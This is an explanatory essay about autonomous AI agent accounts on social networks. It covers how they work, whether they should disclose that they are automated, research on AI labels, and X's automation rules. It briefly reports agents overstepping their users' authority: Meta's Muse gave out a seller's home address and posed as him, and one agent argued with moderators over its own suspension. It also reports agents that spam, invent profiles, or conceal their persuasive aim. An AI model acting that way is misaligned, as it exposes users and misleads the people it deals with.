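# Autonomous Accounts on Public Social Networks: Disclosure, Consent and Platform Rules

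## What is an autonomous account, and whom does it affect?

An automated account, commonly called a "bot", is a social network account whose posts or other actions come from software, with little or no human involvement each time. Many bots follow fixed rules. For example, a weather account might post a warning whenever the forecast wind passes a certain speed. Other bots run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text. Some of these are autonomous agents, which choose their own actions, such as what to post and to whom, without a person approving each one. The operator of an automated account is the person or organisation that sets it up and can stop it.

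Agent accounts now appear where users expect to meet people. In *AI agent accounts on Bilibili and beyond*, Lucia (2026) described a group of them on Bilibili, a Chinese video site, with names such as "Big Fat Fish". They post videos, tag one another and exchange likes in the comments. One account's first video drew more than three million views. Some viewers have installed a browser extension that hides suspected AI accounts, and Bilibili has begun asking its users what they think.

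### From scheduled posts to agents

Saltmouth Boats is an invented account on which Joan, a retired deckhand, posts about the ferries from a small harbour. She could run it in five ways, each leaving more to software than the last.

1. Joan writes her posts on Sunday evening and a scheduler publishes them through the week. Software presses the button, and she has done everything else.
2. A language model drafts the posts. Joan reads each one, bins some, corrects others and publishes the rest. Facebook offers sellers something similar: Meta (2026) announced a tool that turns a seller's photographs into a draft listing with a suggested price.
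3. A script watches the ferry company's timetable and posts "No 07:40 boat today" whenever that sailing drops out. Joan wrote the rule and the wording once. She may be asleep when it fires, but she knows exactly what it will post.
4. A language model answers anyone who mentions the account. Joan can't predict the wording any more, though the software still waits for somebody to ask. X opened this arrangement to companies in August 2026, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X launches API for business chatbot accounts*.
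5. An agent reads the local feed and decides for itself what to post, whether to join an argument about harbour fees, and whom to follow. Joan may find out the next morning. Luna, a virtual singer on X, has this sort of freedom, according to Lucia, and its developer added that Luna could manage a cryptocurrency wallet.

Saltmouth Boats is still a person's account when Joan uses a scheduler or a drafting tool, because she acts each time. The timetable script makes it an automated account, even though the script uses no AI. The model that answers mentions is a borderline case of autonomy, because it writes its own replies but can't choose when to post.

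Real accounts can move along this range. *Cyborgs for Strategic Communications on Social Media* describes accounts that a person runs at some hours and a script at others, so that detection software classes the same account as human one week and as a bot the next. A person may also be directing an account whose profile says "agent". Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that opened in January 2026, officially admits only AI agents. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to work out how many of them were acting alone. Agents on Moltbook wake on a timer, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly even intervals, while a person prompting it will make the intervals less even. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li counts as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above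 1.0, which Li counts as human-influenced.

The measure is indirect. An agent that wakes every four hours and usually posts nothing would also leave irregular gaps, so some of that 54.8% may have had no human involved. Li also reports that after a 44-hour shutdown, when every operator had to reconnect their agents by hand, 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours were irregular ones, against 36.9% overall. That fits the idea that attentive humans were running them. The exact shares are doubtful, but we can't assume that no one is steering an agent account.

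### How an agent account works

Void, an agent on the social network Bluesky, is a convenient example because its profile names its administrator and its code is public. The description below comes from *The Architecture of a Social Agent*, an overview posted by Void's account, void.comind.network, and from *a digital person for bluesky*, the project's documentation. The agent generated the text of both. Their settings and lists of tools are more useful to an outsider than the passages about "digital consciousness", which are part of the agent's persona.

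An autonomous account is built around a language model. Void's was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro when the overview appeared. A model alone only turns text into more text, so the operator adds other parts. Written instructions set the persona and the rules of conduct. Void can revise these with its administrator's approval, so the operator's first version may no longer be in force. Memory carries information from one exchange to the next. It consists of a small block given to the model every time, a searchable record of past conversations, and a long-term store. Some of the memory concerns particular users, and a single argument with Void may leave a lasting entry about the person.

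The program connects these parts in a loop. By default, it checks Void's notifications every 30 seconds. It puts mentions, replies and quotations in a queue, logs new followers and skips likes. For each item in the queue, it fetches the surrounding thread and gives it to the model, along with the instructions and the memory. The model then picks a tool to reply, search Bluesky, read a web page, write a new post or ignore the notification. Another tool signals a halt to all activity. The program runs the chosen tool, and the loop starts again. A setting cuts replies to listed accounts, such as other bots, to 10%.

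An agent can also act without anyone writing to it first if a timer, which developers call a heartbeat, wakes it at intervals. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that many Moltbook users run, does this every 30 minutes by default, according to *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026). Li gives four hours or more as typical for Moltbook, where a configuration file sets the interval. The operator can change the interval.

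The last part is access to the network. Void uses an API, the official interface through which a program reads from or posts to a platform. The program signs in with a password or keys tied to an account, and the platform can limit that traffic, charge for it or cut it off. An agent can instead operate a web browser, clicking and typing on the pages people use. Muse, the personal agent Meta launched in September 2026, can work this way. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that Muse has a dedicated cloud computer with its own browser and keeps working there after its user closes the app. A second program, the Sentinel, has to approve whatever Muse sends to the internet, and Muse is supposed to ask its user before sensitive actions such as sending an email.

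### From playful bots to personal agents

Automated accounts are nearly as old as the networks they post on. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) traced 3,389 bots on Reddit and found that the earliest account dated from December 2005, six months after the site opened. Many such bots were openly mechanical, and people liked them for it. One Reddit bot supplied information about anime, and another produced mock-Shakespearean dialogue. On Twitter, the artist Max Bittker set up @NYT_first_said in 2017 to post each word the *New York Times* printed for the first time.

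Language models first appeared on social networks as a joke among enthusiasts. Around the end of 2020, bots running on GPT-2, an early model, filled dedicated Reddit forums with imitation Reddit conversations, mostly addressed to one another. The number of active bots in Sun and colleagues' data peaked during the pandemic and began to fall early in 2022, more than a year before Reddit started charging for its API. That decline is weak evidence about covert accounts, which are automated accounts that hide their automation or present themselves as people, because the list included only bots that Reddit users had publicly rated "good bot" or "bad bot" at least ten times. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that covert accounts seldom last long enough to collect ten votes.

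Estimates for other networks are much higher. In *The Foundations of Cyber Social Agents*, Ng (2026) puts bots at about 20% of the actors on X and stresses that they are varied and can do good as well as harm. Any such figure depends on what counts as a bot, which researchers have never agreed on. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018) traced confusion over the term back to the 1990s. By the time of *What is a Social Media Bot?* (2025), "bot" had also become a loose metaphor for any user who seems inauthentic.

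Autonomous accounts are harder to count because some people post like machines. Graham and Carlon (2026), in *On the Internet no-one knows you're not a bot*, studied Reddit users who posted the mushroom emoji repeatedly and on a mass scale as an in-group joke. Graham and Carlon use "botting" for repetitive posting by hand, with some software or entirely by software. Repetitive posts alone are therefore poor evidence that an account is run by a program.

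The personal agents of 2026 also blur the distinction between automated accounts and ordinary people's accounts, because they can act through a user's profile and often need none of their own. Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent* reports that Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw, and OpenAI has released its own always-on helpers, called dots. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) describes how Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse agreed a price, gave out his home address and, when the buyer arrived late at night, sent "Yep, I'm here!" from his account. The buyer was dealing with an ordinary person's account that had become automated, and there was no separate bot profile on which a warning could have appeared.

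### Who gains and who loses

Suppose Joan lets an agent run the Saltmouth Boats account. The account can now answer commuters at five in the morning while she sleeps, but she is also responsible for messages she hasn't read. If the agent invents a sailing, people will blame her. Agents are known to make things up. Lucia cites a study of an AI-only social network in which 99.83% of 232,858 mentions of outside accounts pointed to profiles that did not exist.

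A commuter who asks Saltmouth Boats about the last boat may get an answer within a minute, but if it's wrong, she could be stranded overnight. She may also give up some privacy by telling the account about the hospital visit she is travelling for, thinking that a kind local is reading.

A bystander is a user who is affected by an automated account without having chosen to deal with it, and an agent that picks its own targets creates many of them. If an agent answers a man's post about a lost dog with ferry times, the man is a bystander, and so is a reader who has to scroll past six such replies to find the one from a neighbour. The agents of iLands, a company whose customers create AI characters that try to earn money, show what happens when many operators run such agents at once. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) reports that its writer received half a dozen emails from them in two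 days, offering to do his research. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) describes agents that perform useless tasks and then beg for money. According to the company's own *The User-Generated Agent Network*, 5,210 of its agents had also acted on X by 23 October 2026. Bystanders can also benefit, for example from a storm warning they didn't ask for.

Moderators, many of them volunteers, deal with the complaints. Software has long helped them. Reddit's official moderation bot, for example, has posted more than 600 million comments since 2015. Agents create a new kind of work because they can argue with moderators' decisions. jaz (2026), an administrator of a Welsh server on the Mastodon network, complained of being "rules-lawyered" by an agent that had appealed against its account's suspension, arguing that it had done nothing the policy prohibited, and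 had also emailed the help line. Moderators can also hurt people by mistaking them for bots. Willison (2025) quotes Kyle Kingsbury, a volunteer moderator who received account applications that he strongly suspected a language model had written. He worried that a wrong decision "costs a real human being their connection to a niche community".

The platform gains activity, and sometimes fees from developers, but users may stop believing that there are people on it. Meta found that its users were sensitive about this. In 2023 it introduced 28 AI characters on Facebook and Instagram, then removed them in January 2025 after users questioned them and complained that they couldn't block them.

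### Four questions that people run together

Somebody who objects to "a bot" may be objecting to machine-made content, an automated account or something else. Content can be machine-made without the account being automated, and vice versa. A seller who publishes a listing drafted by Meta's software posts machine-made text from an account she runs herself. Software does all the posting for @NYT_first_said, but the words come from a newspaper.

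A separate question is whether the account lies about either. An automated account can be honest about what it is, as Void's profile shows, and a person can deceive readers by passing off a model's essay as her own. Meta presented its characters as AI and later said that humans had managed the profiles, so if readers were misled, they overestimated the automation, which is less usual. Silence is harder to judge. If Saltmouth Boats has a photograph of a ferry and doesn't mention software, it has told no lie, but most readers will assume that someone like Joan runs it.

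Disclosure, the remedy aimed at this problem, means telling other users that an account is automated and, in fuller forms, who runs it and why. Some networks provide a label for this purpose. Operators may be required to use it by the platform terms, which are the contract and published rules that a social network imposes on users and developers.

The fourth question is whether anybody is studying the people involved, which can't be determined from the software or the profile. Sun and colleagues downloaded the complete histories of the bots in their study, together with the posts to which the bots had replied. Their data therefore included the words of many ordinary users, but the researchers changed nothing that those users saw. A field experiment does change what people encounter, by randomly assigning treatments in a place where they ordinarily act. University of Zurich researchers, for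 example, ran an undisclosed experiment on Reddit with AI-written comments. The relevant safeguard here is informed consent, which means that people freely agree to take part in research after being told what it involves. A label isn't enough for this, because Joan's commuter would learn from it that software is answering her, but not that a researcher has set it to be curt with every second person to see who gives up.

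## Should an automated account say that it is automated?

Operators should nearly always disclose that an account is automated if it posts among people. The reasons for disclosure vary in strength and depend on how the operator misleads people. Some call for much more than the word "bot" on a profile.

### Silence, denial and an invented life

Joan can hide the agent that runs the Saltmouth Boats account by not mentioning it in the profile. She can also let it answer "No, I'm a person" when a commuter asks, or instruct it to post as Old Pete, a skipper with thirty years on the boats.

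An account that doesn't say it is automated misleads people only where they have reason to expect a person. It would fool nobody on Moltbook, and hardly anybody if it just repeated one sentence whenever a sailing was cancelled. It does mislead people on a town's local feed, where a chatty account with views on harbour fees looks like a neighbour. Denying that the account is automated is worse, because the commuter who asks has shown that the answer matters to her, and the lie closes off her easiest way of finding out. Old Pete's biography misleads readers even if nobody asks, because it gives them false reasons to trust him about the tides and to feel sorry about his knee.

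An operator can end up with an account like Old Pete without telling it to lie. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) ran online discussions among 221 students and added AI agents to some of them. Agents without a persona tended to ask questions, while agents with one more often shared "personal experiences". If Joan writes "friendly old skipper" into the instructions, the account will probably tell made-up stories about life at sea.

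### What other people lose

Deceiving people is usually wrong even when it does them no harm. The commuter may get the right time for the last boat and still object that Joan let her confide in a program. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) accept this, although they found a benefit in concealment in their experiment. They write that respect for the autonomy and dignity of the people who deal with a machine requires letting them decide whether it may hide what it is.

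This argument is weak for readers who wouldn't care, such as someone who only wants a tide time. But Joan can't tell in advance which readers those are, and a label takes them only a moment to read. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt proposed a similar presumption in Nature Middle East (2019). He hoped that "we default to a right to know in most situations", and at a minimum where the interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

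Readers also need to know the source to weigh what they read. When Joan writes that the gangway was icy this morning, people believe her because she was standing on it. An agent that posts the same sentence has at best read it somewhere. Without a label, readers have to guess. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed some participants an AI-written policy message without naming an author. Of these participants, 39% thought a person had written it, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest weren't sure.

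A label won't necessarily help readers judge better. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which participants read Airbnb profiles written by people. Participants trusted a profile less when it was attributed to AI, but only if they believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. A social network with agents on it is also a mix, so readers may doubt a labelled ferry account too much, even if its timetable data is better than Joan's memory. She can reduce the problem by stating where the data comes from.

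People also give time and sympathy to automated accounts they take to be human. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with over 6,000 participants. People rated identical AI-generated messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had sent them. Participants who merely suspected that AI had helped also felt less supported. Someone whom Saltmouth Boats consoles after a funeral would therefore value its messages less if she knew the account was automated.

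The same may hold for sympathy that people give. In *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences*, readers felt somewhat less empathy for stories by ChatGPT than for stories by people, and the gap grew from 0.18 to 0.49 points when the researchers revealed who had written each story. But the gap disappeared when ChatGPT wrote its story in response to one of the reader's own, even when the reader knew ChatGPT had written it. Some people will sympathize with a character they know a program invented. Disclosure leaves them free to do so, and spares others from worrying about someone who doesn't exist.

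Undisclosed accounts can also make an opinion look more widely held than it is. Suppose the harbour authority proposes higher fees and fifty accounts object, but Joan's software runs forty of them and ten other people run the rest. Only eleven people have objected, though every comment may be reasonable and Joan's accounts may even state her sincere opinion. A label on each automated account would help the authority discount them, but it wouldn't reveal that one person was behind all forty. To show that, the accounts would have to name their operator or at least carry a common mark.

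Haeg's *The Ethics of Political Bots* (2017) offers a limited defence of letting private individuals run bots to influence political opinion. One can accept that a resident may use software to spread her views more widely without accepting that she may pose as forty residents.

Finally, someone must be answerable for what an automated account does. *Bots and Responsibility*, part of the online textbook *Social Media, Ethics, and Automation*, compares bots to a donkey that protesters send through the streets with a political message on its side. The donkey doesn't know what it is doing, and the protesters stay anonymous. Bots can likewise separate an act from the people who intended it, and the people who write a bot may not be the ones who run it. A commuter stranded because an agent invented a sailing needs to reach a person who can correct the post and stop the agent. The label "automated"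 doesn't tell her how to reach that person, so this argument supports providing a working contact as well as a label.

### Four objections

Labelling an account as automated is useful even though the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Few posts consist only of arguments that readers can check. Most contain some testimony, and all of them leave things out. Readers who know that a program is following an operator's instructions have a reason to look for the missing facts. It would still be foolish to dismiss an argument just because software made it. If an agent argues that a new harbour fee will fall hardest on small boats and links to the harbour's accounts, readers can check the figures.

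Anonymous speech is also valuable. A ferry worker who exposes faulty lifeboats may lose her job if she signs her posts, but she can say that her account is automated and still withhold her name. Disclosure conflicts with anonymity only when it must include the operator's identity, which helps others hold the operator accountable. A pseudonym and a monitored contact address would preserve most of the anonymity and accountability, but they wouldn't expose a person who runs forty accounts under forty pseudonyms.

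Whether the law should require disclosure is a separate question, and some constitutions limit such requirements. *Automated Propaganda*, a forthcoming article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, argues that laws requiring labels on bot accounts and AI-generated content are misguided. Even if that is right, operators could still have a moral duty to disclose, just as many lies are wrong even though most are legal.

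The objection about stigma is better supported. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, in which over 5,000 participants consistently had less trust in people who disclosed using AI. Disclosing partial use may also reduce trust. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers rated advice from "human + AI" as less empathic and less reliable than advice from a human, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and no better than advice from AI alone. Someone who uses a model to translate her posts or correct her spelling could lose readers' trust by admitting it.

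Someone who publishes each post herself shouldn't have to say that her account is automated, at least under a duty that concerns automated accounts. If the duty also covered her, the label would be less useful, because readers could no longer tell from it whether a person was publishing the posts. Not disclosing a fully automated account is riskier. In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, Schilke and Reimann write that trust falls when people admit to using AI, and falls further when others expose it later.

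People can also suffer when others mistake them for bots. Winokur (2022) calls these mistakes "false bot judgements" and examines how they harm people as sources of knowledge. Honest labels on agents might reduce such mistakes a little by giving readers less reason to suspect everyone else, but labels wouldn't help much if most agents remained unlabelled.

Artists and satirists may need ambiguity about whether an account is automated. Henriksen and Wang complain in *Hello, Twitter Bot!* that bot ethics tends to focus on telling bots from humans and leaves aside the anxieties that a blurred boundary provokes. An artist may want to explore those anxieties. Many bots lose nothing by saying they are automated, and @NYT_first_said was funnier for being a machine. If a work depends on doubt about who is writing, the artist can post a notice such as "This account is an artwork. A person or a program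 may be writing." People who reply then know what they are taking part in. An account that poses as a widow and collects condolences in a bereavement group gives people no such notice.

### Does disclosure make an agent less useful?

It can, as an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues still clearly demonstrates, although it predates today's language models. They recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The partner was either another person or S++, a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection. The researchers told about half of the players truthfully whether their partner was a person or a bot, and told the others the opposite.

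Players cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% with humans, but they cooperated less with any partner they believed to be a bot. This difference was not significant in the first round but was clear by the second. It was about ten percentage points, enough to cancel the bots' advantage. Early distrust may have reinforced itself, because S++ lowers its target payoff when a partner keeps defecting and is then less likely to seek mutual cooperation. The researchers also told another 190 players that people do better if they treat the bot as a human, but those players behaved no differently.

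Disclosure may hurt sales more. YouGov cites an older experiment in which chatbots outsold inexperienced salespeople until they disclosed that they were chatbots, which cut their sales by 80%.

Operators who want to keep such benefits can't ask each user for consent. If Joan asked a commuter for permission to let the agent pass as human, the commuter would learn that it was an agent. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues conclude that people would have to agree in advance to a general policy of letting machines deceive them. They compare this with orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen. But the jury in a blind audition knows that information is being hidden, whereas people on an ordinary network haven't agreed to anything similar. A network could seek such consent by announcing that some of its accounts are undeclared agents and letting users decide whether to join.

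A plain AI label now seems to make a message only slightly less persuasive. Earlier results conflicted. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes one experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written rather than human-written, and another in which an AI label barely reduced the persuasiveness of messages tailored to the reader's personality. Gallegos and colleagues then ran a larger test on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers attributed the message to an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or named no author.

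Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. It rose by an estimated 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human one, a difference that could easily be chance (the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.89 to 0.80). The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Participants noticed the labels, since 94.6% of those in the AI group believed theirs. The sample was designed to detect a difference of three points, so a smaller effect may exist. The study also used topics on which few people have firm views. Older participants, however, responded worse to the AI label than to the human one.

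In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat live with a bot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Attitudes moved 12.6 points towards the policy with no disclosure, and 13.1 points when a card before the chat and a banner throughout both stated that AI was involved. A third group saw the same card and banner and also read the bot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. Their attitudes moved only 6.3 points. They also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it.

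These results answer the operator's worry that a plain "AI-generated" label would make a bot less persuasive, but they also undermine the popular argument that such labels protect readers from persuasion. The other arguments for labels still hold, because a person can have a right to know something that won't change her mind. The bot lost more influence when people learned its purpose, but this is hard to count as an objection to telling them, since that part of its influence depended on their not knowing.

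More detailed disclosure doesn't always reduce an AI system's influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people and a flattering AI system. A basic AI label made no significant difference to how people saw the system. Warnings about flattery slightly lowered their trust in it but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them. Perhaps a general warning about a system's tendencies is easier to set aside than disclosure of its instructions for the conversation about to take place.

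AI labels affect readers' trust in content more than their opinions. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, gave 3,861 British adults a mock news article about a universal basic income. A line at the end attributing the article to ChatGPT lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale and reduced interest in the policy, but did not significantly change support for it. The drop in perceived accuracy was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, so part of it may fade as people become familiar with the technology.

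AI labels reduce engagement most where readers want contact with a person. Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* describes experiments in which Freya Seeger, Michael Wessel and Christiane Lehrer showed almost 700 people posts with different labels. An "AI-generated" label lowered emotional engagement by about 46 percentage points for posts meant to stir feelings, and the drop was about 27 points for informative posts. An "AI-enhanced" label caused roughly half the drop in each case, a more favorable result for assistive tools than the medical study found.

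Carney, Riveros and Tully (2024), in *Made with AI*, compared responses on TikTok before and after the platform made disclosure mandatory. A later version, with eight experiments, attributes the fall in engagement to a weaker one-sided bond between viewer and creator, partly because viewers think the creator made less effort. A disclosure that signals more effort can reduce the loss. In a Reddit experiment by Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, an apparently human account also received more replies than a declared bot. But *It Works When It Works* reports that AI labels had no effect on people's stated intention to engage with political images.

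The results differ partly because the sender matters more in some tasks than in others. A policy message gives the same reasons whether a person or a model wrote it. A consoling message is worth less if nobody felt anything. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player's earnings depend on what the partner does next, so beliefs about the partner affect every move. What people already know also matters. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, at least 98% of every group realised that they were talking to an AI, so they learned almost nothing from the label. Prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because most readers who saw no label in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment did not think an AI had written their message, and the label still made no difference.

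Disclosure need not make an agent ineffective, even at emotional support. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people felt equally heard by an AI and a human when both were accurately labeled. People responded better to the AI's replies themselves, which offset the penalty for the AI label. However, *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports that people still prefer a human when given the choice.

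Saltmouth Boats should therefore lose little by disclosing, as long as people follow it for ferry times. It would lose more if they followed it for Old Pete, but that would be affection they had given by mistake. Disclosure did real harm in the prisoner's dilemma, where people distrusted a partner that would have treated them well, and both sides did worse. But they played only 50 rounds, with a partner that couldn't speak, so the result doesn't show how Joan's followers will behave after a year of accurate timetables.

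### What an adequate disclosure contains

Readers need to know that the account is automated, who operates it, what it is for, and how much of its activity a person checks. Disclosing the automation keeps readers from mistaking the account for a person, and naming the operator tells them who is answerable for it. Purpose matters most when the agent is trying to change people's minds or sell them something, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment showed. They point out that operators can misstate the purpose, and argue that such statements should be binding and open to audit. An operator can help by publishing the agent's instructions, but must then update the published copy when the instructions change.

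Human review is easy to overstate. "With human oversight" might mean that a person reads every draft or only checks the account once a week. A useful statement gives the share of posts that a person reads before publication and makes clear that this person can reject them. Review should also come with responsibility for the text, as it does in the European Union's code of practice on AI labels. According to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), text on matters of public interest needs no label if it has undergone human review or editorial control and somebody has taken editorial responsibility for it.

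All this won't fit in a badge, and long notices can reduce trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people news articles with no disclosure, a single line, or a paragraph that listed the AI's tasks, confirmed human review and supplied an address for reporting errors. Trust scores and subscriptions were about the same with the single line as with no disclosure, but the paragraph lowered both. Yet about two-thirds of the participants preferred the detailed version, and most of the others wanted details on demand. With so few people, the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the preferences suggest showing everybody a short label and putting the rest one tap away.

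### Where it must appear

The profile is the natural place for the full statement. It isn't enough, because many people meet a post in their feed and never open the profile. Labels beside posts can fail as well. Wessel told Sørensen that platforms often make them easy to miss, and cited Meta's own figures, by which about 0.006% of users engaged with its AI labels. (Many more may have noticed one without tapping on it.)

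An operator also can't rely on the platform to disclose that an account is automated. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded AI-generated images and videos containing standard hidden markers of their origin to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled only 61% of them. Those labels also apply only to the content and don't show whether the account is automated.

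Labelling only some of an account's posts as automated may well lead readers to credit the rest to a person. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 877 Germans a series of Instagram-style posts. Labels made the AI images seem less authentic, by 0.27 standard deviations, and the unlabelled images more authentic, by about a fifth of that amount. The second effect is small, and *It Works When It Works* found only limited evidence of it. Even so, the label should accompany every post. The simplest way to do this is to put it in the account's name, which also tends to survive in screenshots. Oda and colleagues note that Reddit's informal code for bot-makers already calls for the word "bot" there.

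An automated account should say that it is automated in its first message, before the other person has spent time on a reply. The statement can be very short. Oda and colleagues' bot said "I'm a bot, beep boop" in messages limited to 100 characters. Disclosing afterwards is a poor substitute. In Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer's experiments, a late label softened the reaction to AI-enhanced posts but not to fully generated ones. For a personal agent that acts through its user's account, the message may be the only suitable place to disclose. A label on Matt Robb's profile would have been wrong on most days, but Muse could have told the keyboard buyer that it was arranging the sale for Robb.

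### When a person approves one post in ten

Suppose that Joan's agent drafts posts all month and she approves one in ten. This probably means that the agent publishes 300 posts and she reads 30 of them beforehand. The other 270 go out unread, so describing the posts as "human-reviewed" would be false for most of them, and "with human oversight" would be true but misleading. If she instead reads every draft and publishes only the best tenth, a person has approved everything her followers see, and the account is hardly autonomous.

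How she picks the 30 posts also matters. If she chooses them at random, she learns something about the rest, but an agent that made errors in 9.5% of its posts would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 30 checks without a mistake. She could therefore find no errors in a month and still have missed about 26 bad posts among the 270 she didn't read. If she reads only the posts about cancellations, she protects people where an error would hurt most, but she learns little about how the agent behaves elsewhere. Counting the 900 replies she didn't read along with the 300 posts, she has checked 2.5% of what the account publishes.

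An honest profile for Saltmouth Boats Bot could read:

> This account is automated. Software writes and publishes its posts and replies. Joan, a retired deckhand, runs it to share ferry news and earns nothing from it. She checks about one in ten posts before they go out, mainly those about cancellations, and doesn't check replies. You can write to the address below to report a mistake or ask her to stop the account.

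The 30 posts that Joan approves should carry the same automated mark as the others, since software wrote them too and a reader might mistake an unmarked post for her own words. She can add "checked by Joan" to those 30. If the European exemption applies to ferry news, it could cover only the posts she approves, and only if she takes responsibility for their content. The agent also needs a record of which posts Joan has read, so that when a commuter asks at midnight whether anyone has checked that the 07:40 is running, it can answer correctly about that post.

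## What do the platforms' rules require?

Joan's honest profile for Saltmouth Boats Bot would satisfy most of X's disclosure rules. Instagram wouldn't require this disclosure if the account showed only boats. The profile wouldn't be enough on LinkedIn, which bans most bots even if they disclose what they are. Platforms also regulate whom an agent may write to and how it connects to the site, and disclosure doesn't excuse breaking those rules.

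### X's rules

X publishes unusually detailed rules across several documents that aren't entirely consistent. The *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, cover what software may do on the network. The *Developer Guidelines* explain the same rules to programmers and add labelling requirements. The *Developer Policy* is part of the contract that an operator accepts in return for API access.

The operator of an automated account that uses the API must switch on an "Automated" label, which appears under the account's name on its profile. The operator must also state in the profile text that the account is a bot and who operates it, and link the account to one that a person manages, so that people can reach somebody responsible. Joan's profile already names her, so she would only have to switch on the label and link to her own account. The guidelines' sample wording gives a company's name or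 an X handle, so an operator who uses a pseudonym could probably comply too.

Most of the other rules cover unsolicited contact. An automated account may reply to or mention people only if they have asked to hear from it or clearly shown that they want to, for example by replying to one of its posts. Following the account isn't enough. The account may send only one automated reply per interaction and must offer an easy way to opt out. It must stop if somebody writes "stop", and under the guidelines, developers should program it to recognise such phrases. On a separate page about restricted uses, X is stricter about consent and tells developers always to get a user's explicit consent before sending automated replies.

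The rules for direct messages are similar. An account can't greet new followers with an automated message, and once a conversation that a user started has ended, it needs permission to message them again. Automated likes are banned. The documents differ on following: the Automation Rules forbid software to follow accounts in bulk, aggressively or indiscriminately, while the guidelines forbid all automated following. An agent that followed the harbour office after reading its posts would comply with the Automation Rules but break the guidelines, so a cautious operator would follow accounts manually.

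Operators also need X's written approval before they let AI write replies, even helpful ones. They must use the official API, and X threatens to permanently suspend any account that automates a web browser instead.

Until early 2026, an operator who ignored the rule on unsolicited replies could still send them, and they might go unnoticed. On 23 February, Cubbins reported, X changed its API to reject a reply unless the author of the post has mentioned the replying account or quoted one of its posts. The limit applies to the Free, Basic, Pro and Pay-Per-Use plans, but not to Enterprise customers or to what X calls Public Utility apps, and it doesn't affect ordinary posts. Roboin's *X cracks down on engagement-farming AI slop with API reply limits* (2026) reports that X made the change because spammers had been using API replies to push generated text into other people's conversations. The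 limit still applied in August, according to OpenTweet's *Fix* (2026), a help page from a company that sells a scheduling service for X.

Some of X's developer terms suit a script much better than an autonomous agent. An applicant for API access has to describe the intended use, the description is binding, and X must approve any substantive change to it. A script that posts cancellations will keep doing that, but an agent that chooses its own actions may start posting about something else, such as harbour politics. The guidelines also make long-term memory difficult. They forbid developers to derive, infer or store information about matters such as a user's health, politics or religion, and require them to delete content within 24 hours of a user's request. If a commuter mentions her hospital visit, an agent with a long-term memory like Void's may well record it. Joan would have to keep such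 details out of the memory, and be able to find and remove any that got in.

### What Joan's agent may do on X

Suppose Saltmouth Boats Bot posts every morning, answers people who mention it, and also searches for "Saltmouth ferry" and replies to every post it finds.

X allows the morning posts. Scheduled information is among the uses it encourages, and the February limit doesn't apply to them. The posts must not mention people who haven't asked for it or repeat what another of Joan's accounts is posting. They also can't be automatic posts about trending topics, so an agent that noticed the town's name trending and joined in to be seen would break the rules. X does permit automated disaster alerts, so a notice that a storm has closed the harbour should be allowed.

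It is less clear whether AI may write these morning posts without approval. The Automation Rules require approval only for AI reply bots, but the guidelines list "AI-Generated Content & Replies" together under a heading that requires approval. Joan would be wise to mention the posts in her application.

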